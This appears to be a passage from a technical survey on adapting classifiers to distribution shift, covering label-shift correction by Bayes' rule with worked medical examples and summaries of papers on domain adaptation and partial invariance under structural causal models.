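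A second test used the activity of ten genes, one of which served as the label. Unmeasured influences were so common that invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features. Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 subsets of the other nine genes, so this experiment tests adaptation without causal knowledge. In the light-tunnel test, they estimated the procedure's cut-offs from the target data with a method that worked well but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theory covers linear regression, not image classifiers, although the trade-off between the size of the shift and the amount of target data probably applies more widely.

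### Correcting for new label frequencies

Labels from the new setting may be unavailable, but unlabelled inputs can sometimes replace them. The simplest case is label shift, for which Bayes' rule turns the old posterior into the new one:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y) / p(y)

Dividing by p(y) removes the old label frequency, and multiplying by p′(y) puts in the new one. Suppose Y = 1 in 50% of the training examples, and its probability given a certain observation is 0.80. The odds are 4 to 1, and since both labels were equally common, the observation is four times as probable under Y = 1 as under Y = 0. If the frequency of Y = 1 falls to 10%, the odds before the observation are 1 to 9. The observation multiplies them by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. The most probable label is now Y = 0, even though p(x|y) is the same. A discriminative classifier can use this correction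 too, provided its original probabilities are accurate.

The new frequency does not have to be known in advance. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 26% of the patients at a new hospital test positive. If π is the share who are sick, then

0.26 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.10. The hospital can work this out without diagnosing anyone, and then apply the correction.

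However, the calculation relies on p(x|y) staying the same. Suppose that half of the patients are sick, as before, but new equipment gives a positive result for only 44% of sick patients and 8% of healthy ones. The share of positive results is again 26%. The correction would put the probability of disease after a positive result at 0.31, when it is 0.22/0.26, or 0.85. Unlabelled test results cannot distinguish the two situations, but a few diagnoses could.

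Butler and colleagues say that shifts in healthcare usually affect several parts of the joint distribution at once. For instance, a model trained on hospital admissions may be used by general practitioners, whose patients are less likely to have the disease and, if they do have it, tend to be at an earlier stage. Both p(y) and p(x|y) then change, and correcting the label frequency deals only with the change in p(y).

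Many adaptation methods train the classifier's features to have the same overall distribution in the old and new settings, without trying to identify what has changed. If the two settings differ in background, this can align the backgrounds instead of the objects. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested such methods on benchmarks with spurious correlations and very few unlabelled target examples, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method is designed for a range of plausible target distributions instead of matching one. It improved on ERM by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on a version of coloured MNIST. Adaptation and worst-case protection can therefore work together when there are too few target data to determine exactly what the new setting is like.

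### When the label's own mechanism changes

Label shift assumes that only the frequency of the label has changed. Goddard and Xiang's *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* allows the whole mechanism that produces the label to differ between environments. For example, a disease might become more common among the young and rarer among the old. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning also learns from unlabelled inputs, but it assumes that it needs to relearn only the effect of the nuisance factor.

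Their method needs at least one effect of the label whose own mechanism stays fixed. Let A be a patient's age, Y the disease (1 or 0) and B a blood measurement that depends on both. Let g₁(a) be the average of B among sick patients of age a, and g₀(a) the average among healthy ones. These two functions are the same in every environment. In the new environment, the law of total probability gives

E′[B | a] = g₁(a) · p′(Y=1 | a) + g₀(a) · (1 − p′(Y=1 | a))

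The only unknown is p′(Y=1 | a), so

p′(Y=1 | a) = (E′[B | a] − g₀(a)) / (g₁(a) − g₀(a))

The labelled training data provide g₁ and g₀, and the unlabelled data from the new environment provide E′[B | a]. The formula requires g₁ and g₀ to differ, since otherwise the average of B would be the same whatever the probability of disease. If B averages 10 in sick 60-year-olds and 4 in healthy ones, and averages 5.5 across all 60-year-olds at the new hospital, then the probability of disease at that age is (5.5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.25. This is the same reasoning that recovered π from the share of positive tests, applied separately at each age.

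The separation has a drawback for individual predictions because it uses the blood measurement only as an average. A 60-year-old with a reading of 10 therefore also gets a probability of 0.25. Using that patient's own reading would require knowing the full distribution of B for sick and healthy patients and applying Bayes' rule again.

With L classes, the basic method needs L − 1 stable effects of the label. The features that take the place of age must include every other direct cause of those effects and must not include anything the label influences. An unmeasured cause of the label does no harm unless it also influences one of the chosen effects. Since the graph is usually unknown, the algorithm tries different features and effects. It favours those with a low estimated error in the new environment and a stable relation across the training environments. A relation can pass that stability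 check and still break in the new environment. A revised definition of a disease, like the change in sepsis criteria that Butler and colleagues describe, could break it by altering who counts as sick and therefore the average reading among the sick.

Goddard and Xiang simulated large changes in both the causes of the label and their influence on it. With two classes and one stable effect, they report an average accuracy of about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network.

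They then predicted the brightness of a green light, divided into three levels, from other measurements in the light tunnel. The experimenters had restricted the brightness to a low range in one environment, a medium range in another and a high range in a third. Goddard and Xiang trained on two environments and tested on the third, with 1,000 examples from each, and repeated every comparison 1,000 times on random subsamples of 750. Ordinary neural networks and logistic regression averaged at most 50% accuracy when the test range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium, which is worse than guessing at random among the three levels. The neural version of the new method beat every alternative in all three tests.

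This is a fair test of whether adaptation helps, but a weak test of whether the more general theory is needed. The experimenters set the green light directly, so the shift mainly changed how common each brightness was and left the light's effects on the sensors the same. That is close to ordinary label shift, but the comparison did not include a classifier corrected for the new label frequencies. Such a classifier might have recovered much of the lost accuracy with fewer assumptions.
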